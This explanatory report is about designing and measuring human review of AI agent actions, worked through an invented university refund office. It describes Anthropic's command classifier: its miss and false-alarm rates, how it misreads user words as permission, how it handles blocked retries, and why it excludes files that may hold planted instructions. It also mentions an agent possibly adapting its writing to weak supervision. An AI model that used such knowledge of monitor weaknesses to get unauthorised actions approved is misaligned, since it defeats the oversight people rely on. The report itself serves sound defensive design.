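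With AI support, the radiologists found more cancer with less work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that they detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

Detecting more cancers is not necessarily better, because screening can find growths that would never have caused trouble. A stronger test is the rate of interval cancers, meaning those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, in a trial of nearly 106,000 women. The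 ratio is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, but it did not establish a reduction. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers and ordinary screening found 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms.

This is the best evidence in this field that sorting cases by machine can save effort safely, but a vendor could overstate what it shows. A radiologist still read every mammogram. The software removed a second reader from low-risk cases, whereas a student office that sorts its refunds by machine usually removes the only reviewer. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains, so part of the gain may have come from the marks rather than the sorting.

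Norwegian screening data show that sorting by score can miss cases that people also miss. The version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%, so the upgrade helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening.

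### Fixed rules and a second model

A fixed rule is ordinary software that compares values. For a refund, it could recalculate the amount from the recorded withdrawal date, require a bank account that has been on file for 90 days, and reject a second payment for the same charge. It gives the same result each time for the same data, and staff can see why it stopped a payment. But it finds only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. The wrong $4,100 refund passes all three checks because the amount matches the incorrect withdrawal date on record, the account is two years old, and nobody has paid the student before.

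A second language model can check things that no rule covers, such as whether an action fits what the user asked for. Auto mode, the classifier that checks commands in Claude Code, is probably the best-documented example. According to Anthropic, read-only actions and edits to files inside the current project skip the check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages.

The first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter that blocks uncertain cases. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The model then reasons at length about the flagged actions. This clears most of the false alarms but also some of the unauthorised actions, which gives the classifier the 0.4% false-alarm rate and 17% miss rate mentioned earlier.

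In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise overwriting its history. A classifier could make the same mistake with a student's message that says "please sort out my account before I leave".

When the classifier blocks an action, the software gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. After a false alarm, therefore, the agent usually has to retry only once.

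Retries are riskier for payments. If a checker missed 17% of wrong refunds and judged each attempt independently, an agent that proposed the same wrong refund three times would get it through 43% of the time. Real attempts would be less independent, but a finance office should still keep a blocked refund on hold until a person has reviewed the case. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, this rule would wrongly send fewer than two of the 400 weekly refunds to the queue.

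Some users of auto mode still approve certain actions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's product blog, quotes an engineering manager at Garner Health who has set it not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each step by hand when he works on live systems. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, but universities also consider both kinds of action risky.

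### A checker that makes the same mistake

If the agent and its checker are similar models, both may mistake 10 September for the date of withdrawal when a student writes "I have been looking after my father since 10 September". Suppose a checker stops 83% of wrong actions. If its misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, between one and two of the withdrawal office's eight serious errors get past it each week. If four of the eight come from ambiguous letters that both models misread, nearly five get past. The checker's average score on a general test would not show the office which situation it was in.

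Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with student records. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers did even worse on the commands that the classifier missed than on those it caught, a hint that commands that are hard for a classifier to judge are also hard for people.

Anthropic tries to keep its classifier independent by limiting its input. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, which might contain hidden instructions. Including this material made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went too far.

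A refund checker can't copy this design unchanged. If the office's system fetches the student's letter as a file, the checker never receives it and can't catch a wrong date. If the checker reads the letter, it may misread it, and a dishonest student could plant an instruction there. It would be better for the checker to extract the date from the letter without access to the agent's answer, and for a fixed rule to compare both dates with the student's last coursework and last login. Those records don't come from the letter, so the comparison can expose a mistake that both models make.

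Sending a person only the cases in which the checker has low confidence is a weak safeguard. In a separate experiment, Yan built a classifier that sorted software tools by what they could do, so that a rule could block a whole category. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending low-confidence results to a person reduced this only to 11%, because most of the errors were made with high confidence, and raised the share of needless interruptions from 4% to 7%.

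People may still approve many unrequested actions even when an automatic check flags all of them. For one group in Yan's experiment, a model first reviewed the agent's 18 actions and flagged all seven that the user had not requested, along with three that were needed. The people who then reviewed the flagged actions approved 46.1% of the unrequested ones, slightly more than the 40.3% approved by people who reviewed all 18 actions themselves. The prompts did not include the model's reasons for flagging an action, though including them might have helped.

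### Rules that users write in advance

Another group in the same experiment set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, and prompts about unrequested actions from seven to 5.7. But these participants approved a larger share of the prompts they still received, and so were less well protected than people without rules. The extra recruits to this group do not explain the gap. It was even larger, at 25 percentage points, among the participants Yan first assigned at random, though only 16 of them had written rules.

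The rules didn't clearly save time either. Participants with rules spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set the rules up, and those without spent 142 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

Few rules settled a decision in advance. Participants chose "never" 16 times, and these rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without a prompt, but also 11 actions that the task required. "Allow" rules let 15 unrequested actions through. "Never" would have been the best choice for private information, because no task that day required any, yet only ten of 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known that in advance, and keeping the decision open probably felt prudent.

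Participants were asked 56 times to approve an action that they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times. They reported feeling about equally in control whether or not they had written rules, so an office can't judge its rules by asking staff how comfortable they are with them.

A university can write better rules than these volunteers could, because it can test them on its records. It can run a proposed rule on last month's cases and count the prompts it would have produced and the good actions it would have blocked. Yan recommends showing users such a preview, and using narrower rules that depend on the recipient or the amount. For example, the rule "Ask before sending any email" would hold all 400 of the withdrawal office's weekly emails for approval, while "Allow the standard withdrawal letter to the address on the student's record, and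 ask about anything else" might hold 20.

### Dry runs, small batches and delays

Claude Code can edit project files without approval because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can review what changed. Student systems rarely offer such a complete record, so an office has to build its own ways to undo mistakes.

In a dry run, the agent works out every change without making it. Stanford University advises staff to use such modes where they exist, in a test environment, before letting an agent act. A dry run of a week's withdrawals also lets the office compare totals. If refunds usually come to about $300,000 a week and the agent proposes $700,000, staff can suspect an error, such as the use of last year's fees, without reading 400 letters.

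Small batches limit how far such a mistake spreads, provided somebody examines the first batch properly before the rest go out. If an error affects one case in 20, a first batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing it. The chance falls to 33% for the withdrawal agent's serious errors, which occur in one case in 50. Small batches therefore help expose a recurring fault but are likely to miss a single misread letter.

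A holding period delays an action after the decision to take it. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This suits only actions that the office already allows without approval. For payments that need approval, even a minute's delay would let the reviewer withdraw an approval she immediately regrets.

Delaying a refund helps little unless new information arrives during the delay. If the office holds each refund for one working day, the housing office can report unpaid rent, and the software can check again for new coursework. The student can help most, as the one person who knows the correct withdrawal date. The office can send a message such as "We have recorded 10 September as your withdrawal date. Is this right?" without taking any of the reviewers' time. The message should leave out the amount, because a student about to receive $2,700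 too much has little reason to report the error.

A message can't be undone once people have read it. In 2009, the University of California, San Diego emailed its applicants, including those it had already rejected, a welcome message meant for admitted students, and then apologised. A holding period alone might not have helped, because the text was probably fine and only the list of recipients was wrong. A fixed rule that compares the number of recipients with the number of offers would quickly catch that kind of mistake.

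For other actions, the office can delay the part that is hard to reverse. When the agent cancels an enrolment, the system could mark the student as withdrawn at once but keep her seat and her library access until the next day. The system should also save the old value of everything it changes. Otherwise, staff who reinstate the student may restore the enrolment and forget the housing contract that the cancellation ended.

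### The withdrawal office with fewer prompts

Suppose the office redesigns its process along these lines. The agent prepares each case as a dry run, and nothing changes until every value is ready. The example, including the counts below, is invented.

| Action (400 a week of each) | New treatment | Prompts a week |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the enrolment | A reviewer reads the letter, confirms the withdrawal date and looks for pending aid requests. The seat stays reserved for a day. | 400 |
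| Update the student record | Ordinary software copies the confirmed date. | 0 |
| Recalculate the aid | Ordinary software applies the formula. Unusual cases go to a reviewer. | 40 |
| Issue the refund | The payment waits one working day, and software rejects duplicates. A reviewer sees refunds above $2,000 or to a recently changed account. | 120 |
| Email the student | Software fills in a fixed letter and takes the address from the student record. A reviewer sees any message with added text. | 20 |

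This leaves 580 prompts a week instead of 2,000, so the two reviewers have a little over six minutes for each, up from 108 seconds. A person confirms every withdrawal date because the other four actions depend on it and cancelling an enrolment affects the student's rights.

An American office would need more prompts, because the safest reading of the federal rules is that an independent person must release any refund that includes federal aid. If 200 of the 400 refunds included federal aid, and 60 of those were already in the queue, there would be 720 prompts in total, with five minutes for each. A university with a rule like Missouri's, which requires a person to review every action, would have to change the rule before it could adopt the design.

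Fewer prompts do not necessarily mean fewer errors. Suppose the week's actions include eight serious errors. Four go to a reviewer, of which three are wrong dates and one is in an unusual aid calculation. The software prevents two more, a duplicate refund and an email to the wrong student. Nobody reviews the other two, a $900 refund that ignores unpaid rent and a routine aid calculation based on the wrong fees. If reviewers catch 75% of the errors that reach them, the office stops five in all. If they checked all 2,000 actions and still caught 75% of the errors, they would stop six.

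The redesign therefore makes sense only if reviewers can't keep up that standard across 2,000 actions, which seems very likely. If they tired as Anthropic's testers did and caught only 8% of errors, checking every action would stop fewer than one error a week. But a shorter queue may not raise the catch rate to 75%. When the Boston hospital halved its interruptions, acceptance of the most severe alerts rose by a factor of only 1.4. With the same improvement, the reviewers would catch about 11% of the errors that reach them. The office would then stop between two and three errors a week, and software alone would account for two of them.

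The reviewers can also easily lose the extra time. If the manager moves one of the two to other work because the queue looks short, the other has three minutes for each prompt. If he keeps both but gives the agent five times as many cases, they face 2,900 prompts a week and have 74 seconds for each, less than before the redesign.

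## Keeping reviewers attentive and independent

Cutting the withdrawal office's queue from 2,000 prompts a week to 580 gives its reviewers about six minutes for each. A reviewer can use that time to work out the withdrawal date from the student's letter or to find reasons why the agent's date looks right. Admissions offices, airports and hospitals have tried ways to keep people alert and judging for themselves. Some take a few minutes a day and others would require twice the staff, but the more demanding methods do not always have better evidence behind them.

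### Two separate scores for each essay

Virginia Tech asks applicants four short questions, and until 2025 two people scored every answer on a 12-point scale. A third person read the answer if the first two scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and an AI model score each answer, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the AI's role is to confirm the human reader's score, and staff still make every admissions decision.

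A Virginia Tech reader has to score each essay herself, whereas a reviewer who only approves recommendations can click without looking. A reader who skips an essay has to guess a score, and a bad guess may send the essay to a colleague. This protection is incomplete, because a reader who gave every essay a 7 would trigger another reading only when the AI's score was below 5 or above 9.

The arrangement also prevents anchoring, provided the reader scores the essay before seeing the AI's score. If the AI's score were already on the screen, a hurried reader could copy it or add a point, and the system would be little better than an approve button. Neither the university's announcement nor its FAQs specify the order of scoring. Dnes.bg's *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ*, a Bulgarian article, describes the person and the AI as scoring each essay at the same time.

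Virginia Tech has published little about the results. In *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025), Juan Espinoza, who heads enrolment management there, estimates a saving of at least 8,000 hours. Removing one two-minute reading from each of about 230,000 answers would save roughly that much, nearly 7,700 hours. The estimate seems to leave out the extra readings when the person and the AI disagree, which would take about 1,500 hours if one answer in five needed one.

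Espinoza also said that researchers had shown the model to be as effective as a person, according to COWC's *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*. Virginia Tech does not appear to have released those tests, or the share of answers that go to a second person. It would be especially useful to know how often that second person agrees with the AI. Frequent agreement would mean that the first readers were making mistakes that the old four-point threshold might have let through, while almost no agreement would mean that the AI mostly creates extra work.

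### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

Comparing two scores won't reveal an error when both are wrong in the same direction. Gecker reports that Virginia Tech trained its model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If earlier readers gave polished writing too much credit, the model has probably learned to do the same, and a new reader with similar taste will agree with it.

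*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* shows how closely a trained model can follow human judgement. Research assistants and admissions officers marked 3,131 application essays for signs of seven personal qualities, and models trained on their ratings reproduced them across demographic groups. In a national sample of 309,594 applicants, the models' scores also helped to predict who would graduate within six years. These results are reassuring about the risk that the software will add a new bias, but a model that reproduces people's ratings will also reproduce their blind spots, so it is a poor check on their judgement.

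A model that hasn't been trained for the task has the opposite problem. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models from the GPT and Llama families. They agreed relatively weakly with human graders and tended to give short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did. Such a model makes different mistakes from the reader, but probably so many that staff would spend most of the extra readings correcting it. A useful second opinion has to be about as accurate as the first and wrong about different cases, and it is hard to get both from a model trained on the judgments of the reader's own colleagues.

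Essays written with AI may pose the clearest risk that the human reader and the AI scorer will make the same error. CNN reports broad agreement among experts that many application essays are now written with AI, and a fluent one could impress both. Both can also underrate an unusual essay. Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor quoted by Dnes.bg, argues that AI scoring rewards predictable writing. If an odd but excellent essay deserved an 11, but a tired reader gave it an 8 and the AI gave it a 7, no second person would see it because the two scores were close.

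An admissions office can avoid this by using two people, but that costs more. UCLA has two people evaluate each of its more than 145,000 first-year applicants and needs over 300 readers, according to the Los Angeles Times. The University of Michigan spends $500,000 a year on 125 to 150 part-time essay readers, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. Virginia Tech's second readers were faculty and staff volunteers, so replacing them with software saved their time but probably little payroll. The university also spent three years developing its model, which a small college could not easily do.

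### Answering before seeing the agent's answer

A registry can use the main idea without building a scoring model. In the withdrawal example, the agent already extracts a date from each letter. The screen could show the reviewer the letter and an empty date field, and reveal the agent's date only after she has entered her own.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked online participants to reduce the carbohydrates in a pictured meal by changing one ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation or a statement of the AI's confidence. Others faced a "cognitive forcing function", an obstacle meant to make people think. They had to choose an ingredient before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it.

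People who faced one of these obstacles, which made them do some of the work themselves, followed the AI's wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice straight away with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefits were larger, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Both drawbacks matter in an office. A manager who chooses between two screens by asking reviewers which they prefer may well pick the one on which they miss more errors. A rise in the office's average catch rate could also come almost entirely from one reviewer, with little change in the other's. The experiment was a short online task, so it can't show whether people still make the effort after six months of reviewing withdrawals.

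The kind of effort asked of reviewers probably matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest asking questions at important moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on, but a busy reviewer can answer "looks fine" every time. A date is harder to fake because software can compare it with the agent's. It is also quick to enter. At ten seconds each, typing 400 dates a week would take the reviewers about 67 minutes in total.

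They would also need time to settle disagreements. Suppose that each week the agent gets three dates wrong and the reviewer misreads eight letters, or 2%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 11 times. Resolving these at five minutes each takes 55 minutes, so the whole measure takes about two hours a week and reveals all three of the agent's wrong dates. If two of the three come from letters so ambiguous that the reviewer picks the same wrong date, it reveals only one.

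When the reviewer and the agent disagree on a date, someone else should settle it. The reviewer will have learned that most disagreements are her own mistakes, and if she can change her date to match the agent's, she soon will. Virginia Tech handles this well by sending large differences to another person. The withdrawal office could show a colleague the letter and both dates without revealing which date came from the agent.

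### Planted errors

Typing a date prevents a reviewer from anchoring on the agent's answer, but it does little about errors so rare that she stops expecting them. Airports address this problem with threat image projection, in which software occasionally merges an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb from a library into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener does not know which images are real. If she flags the bag, the software informs her that the threat was fictitious, and she looks at the real bag again without it. The software also notifies her when she misses a fictitious threat.

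The method makes threats seem more common than they are and tells screeners about misses they would otherwise never hear of. The best evidence for this combination comes from the laboratory. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop volunteers from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short periods of retraining with common targets and feedback after each answer worked. The volunteers kept performing better for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

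The researchers attribute the original misses mainly to people demanding more evidence before they reported a target, rather than losing the ability to see it. The retraining lowered that threshold again, but people who need less evidence to report a target will also raise more false alarms. Planted errors may therefore help a reviewer who has stopped expecting mistakes, but not one who doesn't know the aid rules or can't see the letter.

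The laboratory volunteers had concentrated practice, while airport screeners get isolated images during a shift. Evidence that projected images help screeners find more real weapons is much harder to obtain, because real weapons are rare and airports have good reason to keep their failures secret.

The office equivalent is the seeded test, a known error that staff place in the queue and withdraw before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries, and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Suppose the withdrawal office has 580 prompts a week, four of them with a real serious error, and adds 25 tests. The share of prompts with an error rises from 0.7% to 4.8%, and each reviewer sees two or three tests a day. After each test, the screen could immediately show: "This was a test. The date requested in the letter is 3 November."

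At six minutes each, the tests would take two and a half hours of the reviewers' time. Somebody else has to prepare them, which might take another four hours, although past mistakes make good material. The tests should use copies of cases, so that approving one can't trigger a payment to a real student. The planted errors should also vary, because if every one is a wrong amount, reviewers will learn to check amounts and may look less carefully at who the email is addressed to.

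An easier option, closer to the laboratory retraining, would be for each reviewer to start her day with ten practice cases, about half of them wrong, and see the right answer after each. At a minute a case, this would take the two reviewers less than two hours a week in total and put no false records in the live system. But each reviewer would know the cases were practice, so her score would be weak evidence of how she reviews real cases in the afternoon.

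### A second person who checks apart

Managers often respond to a serious error by adding a second approver. Many hospitals likewise require two nurses to check certain medication doses. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) studied this practice in *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*. Observers followed nurses on the wards of a children's hospital and recorded how they did each check. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's records to find errors.

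When the hospital required a double check, the nurses nearly always did one, but it was almost never independent. The first nurse usually gave the second information that could influence her, such as the dose the first had calculated. The researchers call this a primed check. Required checks were not clearly associated with fewer or less serious errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose without being required to, perhaps because a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt in mind, or because nurses had more time on those occasions.

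The study shows that a rule requiring two people to check is likely to produce primed checks unless the procedure keeps the two people apart. It included too few independent checks to show whether they work better, although it is often taken as proof that they do.

The main argument for having two reviewers check cases separately is that the second may catch more of the first's errors. Suppose the first reviewer misses one serious error a week. If a colleague who hasn't seen her decisions would catch three-quarters of those errors, about 13 a year remain. If the colleague sees her approvals, trusts them and catches only a fifth, about 42 remain. The second reviewer's salary is the same either way. Two people checking together may also each be less careful because the other is there.

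In the redesigned withdrawal office, the person who approves a refund starts from a withdrawal date that a colleague has already confirmed, so she is primed to accept it. Her check would be independent if she were given the letter and an empty date field of her own. In an American aid office, the law already requires a separate person to release federal money, so this would add a minute or so of work per case.

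A second check takes more staff time than any other measure in this section. Repeating the review of all 580 prompts would take another 58 hours a week, close to the two reviewers' entire time. Repeating it for only the 120 refund prompts would take 12 hours, and for the 20 largest refunds, two hours. The university could instead repeat the review for a random sample of prompts. This would protect few students directly, but it may keep the first reviewer more careful, since she won't know which cases a colleague will see.

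### Rotation, practice and expertise

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents gradually wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. Their remedies therefore include changes to people's schedules and jobs as well as to the screen. An advantage of several of these, such as breaks and rotation, is that they do not depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Cost in the withdrawal office |
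|---|---|---|
| Take ten minutes' break in every hour of reviewing | Falling attention during a long session | Ten of the 60 hours |
| Rotate reviewers between the queue and other work | Falling attention, and habits formed by one kind of case | Little if they have other duties, but otherwise the training of a third reviewer |
| Have each reviewer process five withdrawals a week without the agent | Loss of skill | Five hours, at half an hour a case |
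| Send the 40 unusual aid cases to an experienced aid officer | Accepting a plausible but wrong calculation | Four hours a week of a specialist's time |
| Have reviewers report to someone who gains nothing from approvals | Pressure to approve | No review time, but the manager who bought the agent loses some control |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no experiment. It takes most of these measures from research on other kinds of work, so none comes with evidence that it raises the catch rate when people review an agent's actions for approval. Mitchell and colleagues present some ideas as new, including tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. They also suggest watching whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, which could be a sign that the agent is adapting to weak supervision.

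The withdrawal office could try the first of these by counting how often a reviewer opens the letter before approving a large refund. If she learned about the count, she might open every letter without reading it, which would make the count uninformative. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could reuse to judge performance. An office that wants reliable data should probably agree with its staff beforehand that nobody will use the data for discipline.

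Practice without the agent has the best indirect support, because unaided detection fell among the Polish colonoscopy doctors. It is also the only way a newly hired reviewer will learn what a withdrawal involves from start to finish. If the agent separately prepares the same ten cases, staff can also compare the results and find mistakes that neither the reviewers nor the software had been checking for.

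Rotation conflicts with expertise. A reviewer who moves to housing disputes every other week stays fresher, but she sees half as many refunds and may be slower to notice an odd one. In research on people working with AI, people tended to improve the result when they knew more than the system and make it worse when they knew less, so the office should usually put expertise ahead of rotation. It can rotate an aid officer between reviewing aid calculations and doing them by hand, which gives her variety within the work she knows. It should be more reluctant to fill a gap in the rota with whoever is free.

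Together, the measures would take about 31.5 of the reviewers' 60 hours: two for entering dates and settling disagreements, two and a half for planted errors, 12 for second checks on all 120 refund prompts, five for withdrawals processed without the agent, and ten for hourly breaks. That would leave just under three minutes for each of the 580 prompts.

A better plan would be to keep the date entry, the planted errors and the withdrawals processed without the agent, and to limit second checks to the 20 largest refunds. Each reviewer spends only 30 hours a week on checks, so her other work can serve as her breaks from the queue. This plan leaves about five minutes for each prompt. If the office could adopt only one measure, the empty date field would be a sensible choice, because it takes about two hours a week and protects the date, on which every later action depends.

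## Measuring whether an approval step works

The approval rate is a poor measure of review quality, though most offices already know theirs because the software logs every click. In the withdrawal example, a perfect reviewer approves 99.6% of actions, and one who approves everything without reading scores 100%. A reviewer who rejected eight actions a week at random would also score 99.6%, but would stop a serious error only about once every seven months.

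In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*. A university office therefore needs evidence of that assessment. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe and, in its most demanding form, whether it also limits the risks that reviewers introduce. By that standard, an office should record how many errors its reviewers stop, how serious those errors are, and how many good actions the reviewers block.

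### The catch rate on seeded tests

An office rarely knows how many real errors its reviewers missed, but it does know how many it planted. Suppose it plants 50 errors over two weeks and the reviewers stop 40. Their catch rate is 80%, but a sample of 50 leaves a lot to luck. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the office continued for eight weeks and the reviewers stopped 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to 74%–85%.

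Fifty tests are enough to show that these reviewers do far better than the 11% at which refund reviews break even, but too few to rank the two reviewers. If one stopped 23 of her 25 and the other 17, the gap could still be due to chance, because equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time.

The average catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 50 tests contain ten errors of each of five kinds, and the reviewers stop all of them except the wrong withdrawal dates, scoring 80%. In the redesigned withdrawal office, three of the four serious errors that reach a reviewer each week are wrong dates, so the reviewers would stop only one of the four. The office should report the catch rate for each kind of error and weight the average by how often each kind occurs there.

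The size of an error also affects how likely reviewers are to catch it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts from universities in Taiwan to rate teaching videos from 1 to 5 on several criteria, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and told the experts that the AI could be wrong but not that it had been given planted errors. The experts caught 44% of 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of sound scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. An office that plants only $2,700 refund errors will therefore probably overestimate how many $300 errors its reviewers catch.

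The study counted an error as caught if the expert expressed disagreement with the AI's score. Experts rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, but this was not a failure, because an expert who had already recorded a sound score could resist a wrong AI score by keeping their own. A refund reviewer has to act on her disagreement by withholding approval, so if she doubts an incorrect payment but approves it anyway, the office should record a miss.

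Planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert, and so raise the catch rate that the tests measure. If the office stops the tests after a good result, the rate may fall again.

### Planting errors without harming students or staff

In August 2020, three researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty code changes to the volunteers and engineers who review contributions to Linux, a widely used operating system. Their apology, *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), explains that they did not ask permission because the reviewers would then have watched for the faulty changes. It also acknowledges that they wasted the reviewers' effort without the reviewers' knowledge. The three faulty changes never entered the code, but the Linux project banned the whole university from contributing, as Tom's Hardware's *Banned UMN Researchers Apologize to Linux Community* reports.

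An office can ask reviewers for permission to test them without ruining the test. The radiologists in the hospital experiment on rare cancers agreed beforehand, then read the planted cases among their normal work. A student office could tell its reviewers that tests will appear from next month, but not which cases are tests. It should also rule out using the results for discipline. Reviewers who could lose their jobs over three misses in a fortnight will put their effort into spotting tests, and 50 tests are too few to justify dismissing someone.

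A familiar kind of test can still be unfair because of its content. On 18 August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz tested its staff and students with a fake email about an Ebola case on campus. The IT department had reportedly based it on a real phishing email. ITPro's *How not to conduct cyber awareness training* describes panic on campus and an apology from the university's head of information security. The health centre had to publish a notice that there were no cases. A registry should similarly avoid planting a letter that mentions suicide or an assault, because a conscientious reviewer might start trying to reach the student.

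A test case copied from a past case should contain no personal information. Syracuse University, for example, tested its admissions software on old applications that contained none. The approval software should label the case as a test, hide that label from both the reviewer and the agent, and discard any approval before it reaches the finance system. Someone should confirm each evening that every test has closed. The case also has to look ordinary. If every invented student number starts with 99, for example, reviewers will soon notice.

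### Wrongful rejections and decision time

Catch rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is good, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. If the redesigned office's reviewers matched the experts in *EduPanel*, they would stop about two of the four serious errors among 580 prompts a week and wrongly reject 58 good actions, or about 10%. A more realistic rate of 1% would mean only about six wrongful rejections a week, so the office can usually have a colleague check every rejection.

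Counting every rejection of a correct action as a mistake is misleading. Suppose a reviewer sends back a student's refund when the housing office hasn't confirmed whether the student owes rent. Her decision was sound even if the student turns out to owe nothing. The university should record such cases as lacking evidence, or it will teach her to approve actions when information is missing.

Decision time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. At about 240 words a minute, a 200-word letter takes 50 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it eight seconds after opening it has not read it. A long decision time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may have been on the phone. The average can also look acceptable when most decisions were rushed. If she approves 90 actions in five seconds each and spends an hour in total on ten others, her average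 is about 40 seconds.

A new screen can speed up review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an AI agent's work. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An office that judged the display only by speed and staff opinion would have missed this.

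### Random re-review

In random re-review, a second person decides a sample of cases again without seeing the original decision. This can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it measures a catch rate slowly. If the withdrawal office's reviewers stop six of eight serious errors, about one approved action in 1,000 still contains a serious error. A second person who re-reviewed 100 approved actions a week would find one such error about every ten weeks, if she missed none.

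The sample should include actions that went out without an approval prompt. In the redesigned office, two of the eight serious errors never reach a reviewer, so tests planted in the review queue cannot reveal them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the US food-assistance programme, supports looking beyond the cases that software flags. When the AI detected fewer errors than the main model assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did so by combining this with ordinary review. When the AI caught every error it was assumed able to find, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27.

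*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar check for AI companies, which would report the share of sampled outputs with defects and how long each defect took to discover, grouped by severity. Discovery time would be worth recording in a student office too, because staff can often reverse a wrong payment after two days but rarely after eleven months.

Re-review will also count a case as correct if both reviewers misread the same ambiguous letter. Giving the second reviewer information the first didn't have, such as the student's confirmation of the date, helps catch these errors.

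### Appeals and complaints

A decision reversed on appeal is good evidence because an affected person supplied facts that the office lacked, but appeals cover only the decisions that people challenge. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private health plans that can refuse to approve a treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. So about 9% of all refusals were reversed to some extent, about 2% were upheld, and the remaining 88.5% were not appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that four-fifths of the unappealed refusals were also mistakes.

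The reversal rate can also mislead on its own. KFF, a health policy research organisation, points out in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a document. Insurers have to publish percentages but not counts, so one that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have received none. A university should publish counts as well as percentages, for both its appeals and its seeded tests.

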